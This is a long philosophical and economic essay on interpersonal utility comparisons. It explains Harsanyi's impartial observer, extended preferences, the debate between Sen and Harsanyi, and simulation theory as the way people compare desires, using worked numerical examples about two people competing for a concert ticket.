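# Imagining what others want: perspective-taking, sentience and the comparison of one person's good with another's

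## What it means to compare what two people want

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or would gain more from some change. People make such judgements all the time, mostly without noticing. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist John Harsanyi (2008), begins with someone who has a ticket to a Mozart concert but cannot go. Several friends might like the ticket, and the owner will surely consider, among other things, which of them would enjoy the concert most. Voters and officials face a similar question when they decide who should get public help.

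Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only ticket to an evening of Mozart, and a friend of both has to judge who wants it more. The friend will probably try to imagine what the evening would be like for each of them. Ann plays the violin and rarely gets out. Ben talks about Mozart a lot, but he talks a lot about everything, so this may not show how much he wants to go. Most people who try this reach a verdict, but it is much less clear what the verdict is about, because nobody has direct access to any mind but their own, and Ann's and Ben's desires are never in one mind where someone could weigh them against each other.

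### Numbers for one person's preferences

Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. If Ben prefers the concert to the cinema and the cinema to staying at home, then 3, 2 and 1 represent his preferences correctly, and so do 900, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps matter too, so it makes sense to ask whether the step from home to cinema is bigger for Ben than the step from cinema to concert. Most branches of economic theory need only ordinal utility, as Harsanyi points out, but adding up gains requires cardinal utility.

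In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to derive a cardinal scale from choices involving gambles. Sevilla (2009) sets out the procedure in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*. It starts with the best and worst outcomes on a person's list. Each outcome in between is placed on the scale by the probability at which the person is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose Ben is indifferent between the cinema and a coin toss that sends him either to the concert or home. Then the cinema lies halfway up his scale, and his utilities for home, cinema and concert can be 0, 1 and 2. If Ann is indifferent between the cinema and a one-in-three chance of going to the concert and otherwise going home,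 hers can be 0, 1 and 3.

The procedure works only if a person's choices among gambles are consistent in the ways expected utility theory requires. Reading the numbers as amounts of well-being also assumes that people choose among gambles to maximise their expected well-being. Sevilla follows the philosopher John Broome in calling this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers merely express a person's attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance, but Harsanyi disagreed.

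Even if the objection fails, the gambles do not fix the zero point or the unit. If $U$ describes Ben's preferences, then so does $aU + b$, for any number $b$ and any positive number $a$. The function is unique only "up to a positive affine transformation". Tomasik (2006) notes in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that having such functions for two people is not enough to compare them.

| | Home | Cinema | Concert | Gain from the ticket |
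|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, multiplied by 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the ticket does more good if it goes to Ann than if it goes to Ben, 3 against 2. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 10, a coin toss between the concert and home is worth half of 20, which is 10, the same as the cinema. Ben is therefore still indifferent between the toss and the cinema, and all his other choices stay the same too. But the ticket now yields 20 if it goes to Ben and 3 if it goes to Ann, although nothing about Ben has changed. Deciding which of his two rows to put next to Ann's already involves comparing him with her, and no record of their choices, however long, can settle which row is right.

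### Levels and units

The friend has to make a unit comparison, which compares how much Ann and Ben would each gain. A level comparison compares how well off they are. The two comparisons can have opposite results. Ben may be having a wretched year and Ann a good one, yet Ann may still get more out of the evening. Harsanyi thinks most everyday comparisons are unit comparisons.

Moral theories differ in which kind of comparison they need. Utilitarians want the largest sum of utilities, so they need a common unit, but they can ignore zero points. If we add 100 to all of Ben's original numbers, he still gains 2 from the ticket, but Ben at home, on 100, now looks far better off than Ann at the concert, on 3. That would matter for Rawls's maximin principle, in the version that measures people's position by utility, because maximin ranks societies by how their worst-off members fare, and identifying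 those members requires comparing levels.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that either kind of comparison might be possible without the other. Harsanyi adds the restriction that once each person has a cardinal scale, level comparisons also imply unit comparisons. Suppose the friend judges that Ann at home is exactly as well off as Ben at home, and that Ann at the concert is exactly as well off as Ben at the cinema. Together, these two level comparisons imply that Ann's step of 3 is the same size as Ben's step of 1, so Ben's original numbers must be multiplied by 3 to express them in Ann's units. His gain from the ticket is then 6, and he should have it. An extended preference, which is a preference between living one person's life with that person's tastes and living another's life with theirs, is a level comparison. Extended preferences can matter so much because they supply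 the units for Harsanyi's proposal to rank lives by imagining living them.

The numbers being compared could measure how much each person wants something or how much each would enjoy it, and the ticket example makes the two easy to confuse. On a preference-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, while a hedonist counts pleasure and pain. Tomasik guesses that his own self-regarding preferences line up with his pleasures about 90% of the time, and gives a monk's voluntary fast as a case where they don't. Sevilla imagines two people who each have their most preferred outcome, one of them happy and the other depressed, and doubts that they are equally well off. The philosopher Daniel Hausman asks how well satisfied two people's preferences are, which he does not take to be the same as how well off they are, according to *The impossibility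 of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of his essay of that name.

### Empathy, sympathy, mindreading and sentience

Mindreading, empathy and sympathy also need defining, because writers on this subject often use one of these words to mean another. Mindreading is attributing beliefs, desires and feelings to another being, by whatever method. Empathy is taking up another's state in imagination. Sympathy is caring about the other's good. The history of the words adds to the confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, "empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, and until then "sympathy" was commonly used for both.

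Empathy and sympathy can each occur without the other. The friend may see exactly how badly Ben wants to go and not care, or may care about Ben very much but be wrong about what he would like. According to the encyclopedia entry, a detached recognition that someone is in need can be enough for concern, without any shared feeling. The entry also notes that someone may take on another's distress so fully that it becomes personal distress, which is directed at oneself and can crowd out concern for the other person. Projection is a different failure, as when the friend who adores Mozart assumes that Ann does too.

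Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, above all pleasant and unpleasant experience. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, quotes Peter Singer's use of the word as shorthand for the capacity to suffer or to experience enjoyment. Sentience differs from mindreading, which is attributing feelings to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Animal Consciousness* lists sentience and awareness of other minds as separate forms of experience, and an older edition treats them as different kinds of research problem. Whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others is commonly thought open to experiment, while whether an animal feels anything is much more disputed. A mouse in pain does not seem to need an opinion about what other mice are feeling, but some theorists think this appearance is misleading.

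### Four claims

The friend's act of imagination has had to support a good deal of theory. It helps to separate four claims.

1. People learn what others desire by modelling them from their own position.
2. Doing so puts the others' desires on a scale with their own.
3. This capacity underlies sentience.
4. Whatever is to know human preferences needs something like this capacity.

Different authors defend different claims, and none of the four entails the next. The philosopher Alvin Goldman most clearly holds the first two. In *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), he proposed that ordinary people compare utilities by simulation: they run their own decision-making or feeling on pretend inputs and ascribe the result to the other person. (The rival theory-theory, that people apply generalisations about how minds work, is discussed under mental simulation as the way people compare desires.)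 He also held that simulation is reliable for this. Mauro Rossi, in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), treats these as two separate claims and examines the one about reliability. He is right to separate them, because a correct psychological account of how people make these comparisons could describe a widespread mistake.

The inference from analogy is an older account of how one mind knows another. I observe Ann's behaviour, know that similar behaviour in me has a certain mental cause, and conclude that hers has the same cause. This follows only if Ann and I are psychologically alike in the relevant respect. Rough likeness may be enough to tell that Ann is in pain, but saying that her pain is 1.5 times Ben's also requires likeness in intensity, which is a much stronger assumption.

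People who know each other well can come to agree about who wants what more. Narens and Luce (1983) suspected that this growing consensus is the main source of the belief that utilities are comparable, but they described mechanisms that lead two people to total agreement about comparative preference without any true comparability. So even if Ann, Ben and the friend all agree that Ben should go, their agreement alone does not show that a common scale exists.

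A forum post, *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?*, suggests putting two people's desires on a common scale by finding a desire that is plausibly about equal in everyone, such as the desire for water after 24 hours without any. Suppose Alice and Bob desire the water equally, but Alice desires some other thing twice as much as the water and Bob desires it four times as much. Then Bob desires that thing twice as much as Alice does, and we can no longer multiply his scale by 10 without also multiplying hers. This conclusion follows, but it depends on the assumption that their thirst is equal, which one could make without imagining being Bob.

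The step to sentience is longer, because knowing how strong Ben's desire is compared with one's own does not by itself show that there is anything it is like to be the knower. The established views that come closest to linking the two are higher-order thought theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if its owner has a suitable thought about it. Critics object that these theories seem to rule out consciousness in any animal that lacks such thoughts. Even a defender who accepts that result must still connect thinking about one's own states with modelling someone else's. Imagination is also an unreliable guide to whether a creature is conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, grants that people naturally take a cat's experiences to be like something for the cat. He explains this by saying that people have no idea how to imagine a perception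 that is not conscious, so they imagine the cat's perceptions as felt. If he is right, this is a fact about human imagining and leaves open whether the cat is conscious.

People who build artificial agents have contributed to the literature on what any knower of human preferences needs. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that assumes "you are like me". This greatly simplifies its task, because it can use its model of itself as its model of the other. If the other's mind has a different structure, the agent has to learn that structure. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) is also inspired by simulation theory. Both works offer reasons to think that modelling others on oneself is a useful shortcut when the two are alike, but neither shows that it is necessary for knowing human preferences.

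Neither route requires sentience. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), the agent takes another's perspective by using a model of the other with the same structure as its model of itself. The designers set how much it cares about the other as a separate parameter. The forum essay *Sentience-based alignment strategies*, by contrast, suggests that an AI with no access to suffering may not fully grasp what is at stake in harm. This is a conjecture, and it is partly about motive, since a system might accurately predict what people want but have no inclination to provide it.

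### Smith and Robbins

The idea that people understand each other by trading places in imagination is much older than the word "empathy". Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), held that a bystander's emotions correspond to what he imagines, "by bringing the case home to himself", the sufferer should feel. As evidence, he observed that people draw back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's. Smith was explaining fellow-feeling, not trying to measure utility, but Harsanyi named him as a source of his ethical theory in the 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, because Smith had identified the moral point of view with that of an impartial but sympathetic observer.

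Economists raised doubts about measurement. W. S. Jevons wrote in 1871 that a person weighs each motive only against other motives in the same mind, and that there is a gulf between one mind and another. Lionel Robbins made the point influential in 1932, when he denied that comparisons of utility between people have scientific status. Later readers often credit him with a stronger claim, but in his follow-up, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". A writer on Mises Wire points out that he did not dismiss the comparisons as meaningless there. This concession is somewhat more credible because the site promotes the Austrian school of economics, whose members reject such comparisons outright and would have liked Robbins as an ally.

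His profession took the stricter course. Andrea Scarantino, in *Values in Economic Science*, dates the New Welfare Economics to 1939 and counts the elimination of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations. Economists who give up these comparisons can still approve of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. That standard doesn't help Ann and Ben's friend, because whoever has the ticket would lose by giving it up. In Tomasik's harsher example, a billionaire who feels no empathy walks past a homeless girl. Buying her a winter coat would not be a Pareto improvement, because it would leave him with less money. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that if utilities could not be compared, there would be little left to say in rational ethics.

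Around the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant view among economists was that they should avoid comparing different people's well-being, but many subfields now accept such comparisons, writes Matthew Adler in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014). In particular, economists who evaluate policies with a social welfare function start with a utility number for each person in each possible outcome. Somebody still has to choose the unit for each person's numbers before the function can rank the outcomes.

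## Harsanyi's proposal to rank lives by imagining living them

Harsanyi proposed to find the unit by using one person's preferences about both lives. Ann and Ben each rank only their own prospects, so their choices don't connect the two scales. But if the friend can imagine being each of them at the concert, with that person's tastes, and prefers one to the other, then both lives are in one person's ranking. The procedure that gives Ben a scale for his own prospects should then give the friend a scale for these lives too. This is the best argument that imagining other people's desires puts them on a common scale.

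People do seem to have preferences of this kind. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that it is perfectly acceptable English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. John can't act on this preference, but the same is true of some ordinary ones. They take from the economist Kenneth Arrow the example of a sick person who would prefer to be well and has no way to bring it about. (They go on to argue that extended preferences are nevertheless a poor basis for comparing well-being.)

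### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi wanted these comparisons for a theory of morality. Suppose someone has to choose between two distributions of income, knows every income in each, and has an equal chance of ending up with any of them. They can't favour their own position, because they don't know what it will be. Harsanyi held in 1953 that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have in this kind of ignorance. The economist William Vickrey had made much the same argument in 1945. According to *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin 2001), Vickrey gave it one paragraph and Harsanyi two pages without any symbols.

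Vickrey's chooser is like an immigrant who compares countries without knowing what he will earn in each, but who keeps his own tastes. Harsanyi came to think that this was not impartial enough. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he required the observer to have an equal chance of taking over each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" as well as their circumstances. Without this requirement, a friend who adores Mozart could project his own tastes onto Ann and judge her evening by how much he would enjoy it.

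The assumption of equal chances is open to doubt. Harsanyi moved from impartiality to ignorance, and then from ignorance to equal probabilities, and Mongin finds neither step logically compelling. The second step relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which has well-known objections. Rawls also put his choosers behind a veil of ignorance, but he did not let them use probabilities, and he concluded that they would choose by maximin. Mongin takes a middle course and lets each observer have their own probabilities. This still leads to a sum of utilities, but the sum depends on the observer and need not weight everyone equally.

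The comparison between Ann and Ben doesn't depend on this dispute. The probabilities affect how much each person counts in the observer's total. The observer compares the two lives using extended preferences, and would still need them if the chance of being Ann were one in three.

### Extended preferences and the principle of acceptance

The pair $(x, j)$ stands for being person $j$, with $j$'s tastes, in state of affairs $x$. An extended preference ranks such pairs. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena and Laurence are choosing dinner in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. The observer therefore ranks four lives: Makena's with meat, Makena's with fish, Laurence's with meat, and Laurence's with fish.

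Harsanyi restricted the ranking by a principle of acceptance. When the observer compares two possible lives of the same person, the observer must rank them as that person does:

$$(x, j) \text{ is better than } (y, j) \text{ exactly when } j \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } y.$$

If Makena prefers meat to fish, even a vegetarian observer has to rank being Makena with meat above being Makena with fish. Harsanyi's reason was that a person's interests depend on "his own personal preferences" and not on what somebody else thinks is good for him (Harsanyi's 1977 book, quoted in Gandjour (2024), *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*). However, he excluded irrational and antisocial preferences.

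Acceptance still allows six strict rankings of the four lives. In one, being Makena is better than being Laurence whatever either eats, and in another the reverse is true. Sen gives a harder example, in which one person is a devout Muslim and the other a devout Hindu. The Muslim would rather not eat pork and the Hindu would rather not eat beef, but these preferences don't settle whether it is worse to be the Muslim who has eaten pork or the Hindu who has eaten beef.

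To answer questions like this one, the observer has to use "imaginative empathy", as Harsanyi called it in a 1982 passage that Adler quotes. The observer asks what they would prefer if they were in the other person's position and had that person's taste, education, social background, cultural values and psychological make-up. This is a lot to imagine, but people attempt roughly the same thing when they say they would hate to be in somebody's shoes. Harsanyi's observer only has to do it more thoroughly.

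### From the observer's gamble to an average

The last ingredient is expected utility theory. Assume that the observer's preferences among gambles over lives are consistent in the ways the theory requires. There is then a function $V$ that gives each life a number, such that the observer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of $V$. In a society of $n$ people, the observer has a chance of $1/n$ of living each person's life, so the value of state $x$ is

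$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}V(x,1) + \frac{1}{n}V(x,2) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}V(x,n).$$

Now apply acceptance. If we look only at Ben's possible lives, the observer must rank them, and gambles among them, exactly as Ben does. So $V$, restricted to Ben, is one of Ben's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. The same goes for everyone else. If we write $u_j(x)$ for $V(x,j)$, we get Harsanyi's result:

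$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x).$$

The impartial observer prefers whichever state has the highest average utility. If the number of people is fixed, that state also has the highest total utility, so the observer chooses as a utilitarian would.

Ben's choices alone fit many utility functions, and so do Ann's. $V$ determines one function for each of them. Choosing that pair of functions is the interpersonal comparison, and the observer has made it by deciding which of their possible lives are equally good to live.

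### Converting Ben's numbers into Ann's

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's scales now cover their whole lives instead of one evening. The friend imagines various lives and makes two judgements. Being Ann at her 0 is exactly as good as being Ben at his 2, and being Ann at her 10 is exactly as good as being Ben at his 7. Because each scale is unique up to a positive affine transformation, Ben's number $u$ must convert to Ann's scale by some formula $au + b$. The two judgements give two equations:

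$$2a + b = 0, \qquad 7a + b = 10.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $5a = 10$, so $a = 2$ and $b = -4$. A value of $u$ on Ben's scale therefore equals $2u - 4$ on Ann's, and each of his units is worth two of hers.

Two matches are enough to commit the friend to many others. Consider a coin toss that gives being Ann at 0 on heads and being Ann at 10 on tails, and another that gives being Ben at 2 on heads and being Ben at 7 on tails. The friend is indifferent between the two results for heads and between the two results for tails, so expected utility theory requires indifference between the tosses. By acceptance, the toss between Ann's lives is as good as being Ann at 5, and the toss between Ben's is as good as being Ben at 4.5. So being Ann at 5 must be as good as being Ben at 4.5, and indeed $2 \times 4.5 - 4 = 5$. If the friend imagines these two lives directly and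 finds Ben's clearly better, the friend must give up one of the judgements. This check can catch an observer whose judgements are haphazard, but not one who consistently overrates how good it is to be Ben.

The conversion can reverse a decision. Suppose the friend has to choose between two arrangements:

| | Ann | Ben | Ben, converted | Average in Ann's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement X | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
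| Arrangement Y | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If we add the original numbers, X is better, with a total of 10 against 9 for Y. After conversion, Y is better, because in the move from X to Y Ann loses 3 units and Ben gains 2 of his own, which equal 4 of hers.

We could also leave Ben's numbers as they are and write the average as $W = \tfrac{1}{2}u_{Ann} + u_{Ben} - 2$. Ben's numbers now seem to have twice the weight of Ann's, although the ranking of X and Y is the same. Whether the observer treats Ann and Ben equally therefore depends on whether $2u - 4$ expresses Ben's welfare in Ann's units. This is why Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted sum of well-being.

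Harsanyi used the term "conversion ratios" for the numbers that put everyone's utilities into a common unit. Gandjour objects that these ratios can't reflect how intense people's preferences are, because their purpose is to give everyone a uniform scale. He seems to confuse Harsanyi's method with one that makes everyone's scale run between the same two numbers. If Ann's and Ben's scales both run from 0 to 10, the conversion stretches Ben's so that it runs from −4 to 16. His scale is then twice as wide as Ann's because, by the friend's judgements, more is at stake for him. Those judgements may be wrong, but a common unit does not by itself rule out differences in intensity.

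### Why observers should agree

Suppose a second friend, just as careful as the first, agrees that being Ann at 0 is as good as being Ben at 2, but thinks that being Ann at 8 is as good as being Ben at 10. This friend converts Ben's utility $u$ to $u - 2$ on Ann's scale. X then has an average of 4 and Y an average of 3.5, so X is better. The two friends rank X and Y in opposite orders, even though both respect Ann's and Ben's own preferences and satisfy expected utility theory.

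To exclude this, Harsanyi must assume that all observers have the same extended preferences. Mongin shows that this doesn't follow from Harsanyi's other assumptions, although Harsanyi's 1977 presentation may suggest that it does. Without this assumption, the theorem gives each observer a separate average of utilities that depend on the observer.

Harsanyi's argument for agreement starts from the causes of people's preferences. Ann's and Ben's tastes differ because their genes, education and experiences differ. Let $R$ list all the psychological characteristics that result from these causes and explain why people's preferences differ. The utility of someone with characteristics $R$ in position $A$ is then $V(A, R)$, where $V$ represents the psychological laws that connect characteristics and circumstances with utility. Since $R$ contains everything that makes people's utility functions differ,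 Harsanyi concludes that $V$ is the same for everyone. So if the two friends disagree about Ben, at least one of them is wrong about his characteristics or about the laws. Similarly, Harsanyi recommended in 1955 that when two people have opposite preferences, we should try to find the psychological differences responsible, and then judge how much those differences raise or lower each person's satisfaction.

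This argument requires the same laws to hold for everyone. Harsanyi's similarity postulate is the assumption that people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences and reactions. If Ben had a double with the same genes and the same past, who said and did exactly what Ben would in every situation, nothing in the double's behaviour would rule out his enjoying everything ten times as much. As Gandjour reports, Harsanyi defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. A tenfold difference between Ben and his double would have no cause, and there would be no more reason to suppose a factor of ten than a factor of three.

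This defence is convincing for doubles, but it helps much less with Ann and Ben, who have different genes and different pasts. If we multiply the numbers for Ben and everyone exactly like him by 10 and leave Ann's unchanged, people who are exactly alike still have the same numbers. The postulate therefore still holds, but the conversion between Ben and Ann has changed. To choose between the two conversions, we need a psychological law about how strongly people with different characteristics feel things. Much of the disagreement with sceptics about comparisons is over whether such laws exist.

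Harsanyi acknowledges that people know little about these laws. In practice, he says, they use their own very imperfect estimates of $V$ and should expect significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultures and social backgrounds. He also describes meeting people who claim to get great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy. He may have no way of telling whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on cases this hard. He also argues that a judgement can easily be mistaken without being meaningless, which is correct provided there is a fact for the judgement to get wrong.

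It is unclear how much imagining this version of the theory requires. On Mongin's reading, the observer uses psychological laws to work out what they themselves would prefer under the influences that shaped Ben's preferences, and doesn't have to enter anyone's state of mind. Adler, by contrast, takes Harsanyi's talk of standing in another person's shoes literally, which is one of his reasons for replacing empathy with sympathy in his own account. Harsanyi's writings contain both ideas, and the most natural way to combine them is to treat imagination as people's everyday method of estimating $V$. In that case, only the laws give a reason to expect agreement, and two people with equally vivid imaginations could still disagree. Broome, Mongin, and Greaves and Lederman all deny that even fully informed observers would have to agree.

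### Arrow's extended sympathy

Arrow discussed judgements of the same form, that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another, and called them judgements of extended sympathy. The name is unfortunate, because the judgements require imagining being in someone's position but don't require caring about them. According to Harsanyi, economists who use only ordinal utility, as Arrow does here, can accept the function $V$ but must read it as only ranking lives, so they can compare levels of utility but not gains.

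The two arrangements in the table show how much this leaves out. In Ann's units, the four lives are worth 7 (Ann in X), 6 (Ben in Y), 4 (Ann in Y) and 2 (Ben in X). If only the order matters, we can replace each number with its square, which gives 49, 36, 16 and 4. Maximin still favours Y, because the worst-off person has 16 in Y and 4 in X. But the totals are now 53 for X and 52 for Y, so the sum favours X instead of Y. The friend can therefore use Arrow's judgements to identify who is worst off, but not who would gain more from the ticket.

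### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Arrow's version only ranks lives. Harsanyi thought that the observer's preferences among gambles over those lives also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between lives. Sen objected in the 1970s that these sizes need not measure differences in welfare, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

Suppose a person's welfare is the square of the number in Ann's units, at least for numbers above zero. The friend still prefers Y to X, and nobody's choices change. But total welfare is higher in X, by 53 to 52, so the friend is maximising the sum of the square roots of people's welfare rather than total welfare. This rule gives extra weight to gains for those who have less. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and it is a rival of utilitarianism.

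The explanation of how people gamble changes. Because Ann was indifferent between the cinema and a one-in-three chance of the concert, the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale puts the concert three times as far above home as the cinema. If her welfare is the square of these numbers, the concert is nine times as far above home. The gamble then offers her 3 units of welfare on average, but she values it the same as 1 unit for certain because she is very cautious. Nothing in her choices shows which description is right. Reading her von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers as amounts of welfare means accepting Bernoulli's hypothesis, and the comparison between people now depends on that hypothesis too.

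The objection doesn't affect the friend's two matches. If being Ann at 0 is exactly as good as being Ben at 2, that remains true however we stretch the common scale. The objection threatens only the unit comparisons, which utilitarians and the owner of the ticket need.

Sen and Harsanyi argued about this for some time but rarely addressed each other's arguments. Greaves quotes Sen's remark that there is "no obligation" to use von Neumann–Morgenstern values whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi replied that if we use these numbers to represent people's interests when we evaluate policies, refusing to call them welfare is mere camouflage. Sen also wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker complains that the other's welfare numbers have no connection with observed behaviour. The other answers that the same is true of von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers for choices between being one person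 and being another. This is a good answer because nobody has ever faced a real gamble between being Ann and being Ben. Harsanyi therefore can't demand behavioural evidence from Sen without undermining his own extended preferences.

Greaves nonetheless defends Harsanyi by comparing well-being with the size of a cube. A cube "twice as big" as another might have twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, she argues, before decision theory the word "well-being" did not determine whether one improvement in a person's life was twice as large as another. Harsanyi gave it a more exact meaning by choosing the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, so there is no further fact about well-being that he failed to prove. She also thinks the scale is a reasonable choice because it comes from judgements about which gambles are better for a person, so it is bound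 to reflect how much each change matters to them.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) try to answer the objection directly. Their reply concerns Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, which he added in the 1955 paper, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2016). The theorem does not require anyone to imagine living other people's lives. If individual and social preferences all satisfy expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the social ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin start from a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and assume that it extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. They then prove that any observer who meets those conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum. Greaves thinks they take for granted an independent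 measure of well-being that does not exist.

Greaves's own reply works better on some theories of welfare than on others. If a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, it is hard to see what besides those preferences could measure the size of an improvement, and preferences among gambles are a natural candidate. A hedonist has less reason to accept the reply, because pleasures might have intensities that those preferences don't reflect. Greaves allows that the critics would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to some other scale, such as one that counts steps between states of pleasure. Her reply also concerns only the sizes of steps within one person's life. To put Ann's and Ben's numbers in the same unit, the friend still has to find two matches between their lives by imagining both.

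## Mental simulation as the way people compare desires

Harsanyi's observer finds matches between Ann's life and Ben's by imagining both. In 1995, Alvin Goldman claimed that people compare utilities by simulation and that simulation is reliable for this purpose. These claims would explain how such imagining works and why anyone should trust it. Goldman starts with how ordinary people make comparisons, then asks whether their method is reliable.

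### One simulation in stages

The stock example is predicting a decision. Suppose the friend wants to know whether Ben would give up a Saturday shift to hear Mozart. The friend pretends to have Ben's beliefs and desires: the shift pays well, the rent is due, and there will be no other chance to hear Mozart this year. The friend's own decision-making system then works on these pretend states "off-line", meaning that the friend doesn't act on the decision it reaches. Finally, the friend predicts that Ben will decide the same way. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* calls this last stage transference and divides it into two steps. The friend classifies the result as a decision to go, then infers that Ben's decision will be of the same kind.

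The friend must also keep their own preferences out of the process, which Goldman calls quarantine. Aboulafia, in *Through the Eyes of Mad Men*, illustrates its failure with a scene from the series. A teacher who lost her father when she was eight hears that a pupil's grandfather has died. She is overcome by how the girl must feel, and doubts that the girl's father can understand such a loss, although he too lost his father as a child. That evening she telephones to apologise for overdoing it. Aboulafia complains that Goldman never explains how people learn to hold their own perspective back. Goldman's neurological evidence comes from one stroke patient who had trouble doing so, and one study linking the damaged part of her brain to this ability.

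The friend also has to try to feel something like Ben's longing, not just suppose that he has it. Goldman distinguishes supposing from what he calls enactive imagining, in which people try to produce in themselves a state like the one they are imagining. The friend can suppose that Ben longs to go without feeling anything, just as they can suppose that Mars is twice its actual size. But supposing that his longing is strong gives the friend no new evidence that it is.

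### Where strength could enter

Simulating a decision need not involve comparing the strength of desires. If the friend imagines Ann and then Ben being offered the ticket, both simulations may end in "take it". Simulating Ben's choices among gambles would not help either, because we could multiply his scale by 10 and it would still fit even a perfect record of those choices.

Simulated feelings are more promising. The friend imagines being Ann and learning that the ticket has gone to someone else, then imagines being Ben and learning the same. Each exercise may produce a pang of disappointment. Both pangs occur in the friend's mind, so the friend can judge which is stronger, using the friend's own scale for both.

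Suppose the pang is 6 for Ann and 4 for Ben. Ann's real disappointment may be $a$ times as strong as the one the friend's mind produces from the same inputs, and Ben's may be $b$ times as strong. Ann is then really more disappointed than Ben when

$$6a > 4b, \quad \text{that is, when } \frac{b}{a} < 1.5.$$

Someone who compares two people's desires by imagining having each one can reach the right verdict even if people differ somewhat in how strongly they feel things. There is more room for error when one desire is much stronger than the other. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't mind chowder. The children agree to have the chowder. If imagining Adam's side produces a feeling nine times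 as strong as imagining Eve's, the verdict for chowder is wrong only if Eve feels things more than nine times as strongly as Adam.

But simulation can be circular. To pretend to want the concert as Ben does, the friend has to give the pretend desire some strength. If that strength comes from what the friend already believes about Ben, the friend has made the comparison before the simulation begins. The friend can avoid this by first imagining the circumstances behind a desire, such as the weeks Ann has spent at home, and letting the desire arise from them. This should be easier with loneliness or hunger, which the friend has felt, than with a violinist's desire to hear a particular soloist.

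### Whether simulation is reliable

Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a hidden form of theorising. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much physics I know. Goldman replied in 1989 that a simulation can be driven by a process as well as by a theory. If the friend's pretend states resemble Ben's real ones, and the friend's decision-making works like Ben's, the result should resemble Ben's decision even if the friend knows no psychology. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality, and Restricted Simulation* quotes the philosopher Jane Heal's analogy of a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. Engineers can learn from the model without a full theory of flight, provided it behaves like the real aircraft.

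The case for reliability therefore rests on people's shared psychological make-up. We can test whether people are alike in how they decide, because we can see whether Ben gives up his shift. We can't test $b/a$ this way, since a Ben who felt everything ten times as strongly could make the same choices. So a good record of predicting choices is weak evidence that the friend can compare the strengths of people's desires.

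The best evidence that people simulate feelings comes from brain damage. Goldman and Chandra Sripada surveyed findings on fear, disgust and anger in 2005. Patients who had lost much of their capacity to feel one of these emotions also had trouble recognising it in other people's faces, although they still understood what the emotion was. We would expect this pairing if people recognise disgust by using the same part of the brain that produces it. But these patients struggled to tell *which* emotion a face expressed. To support comparisons of strength, the evidence would have to show that the observer's response tracks *how much* the other person feels, and does so equally well for different people.

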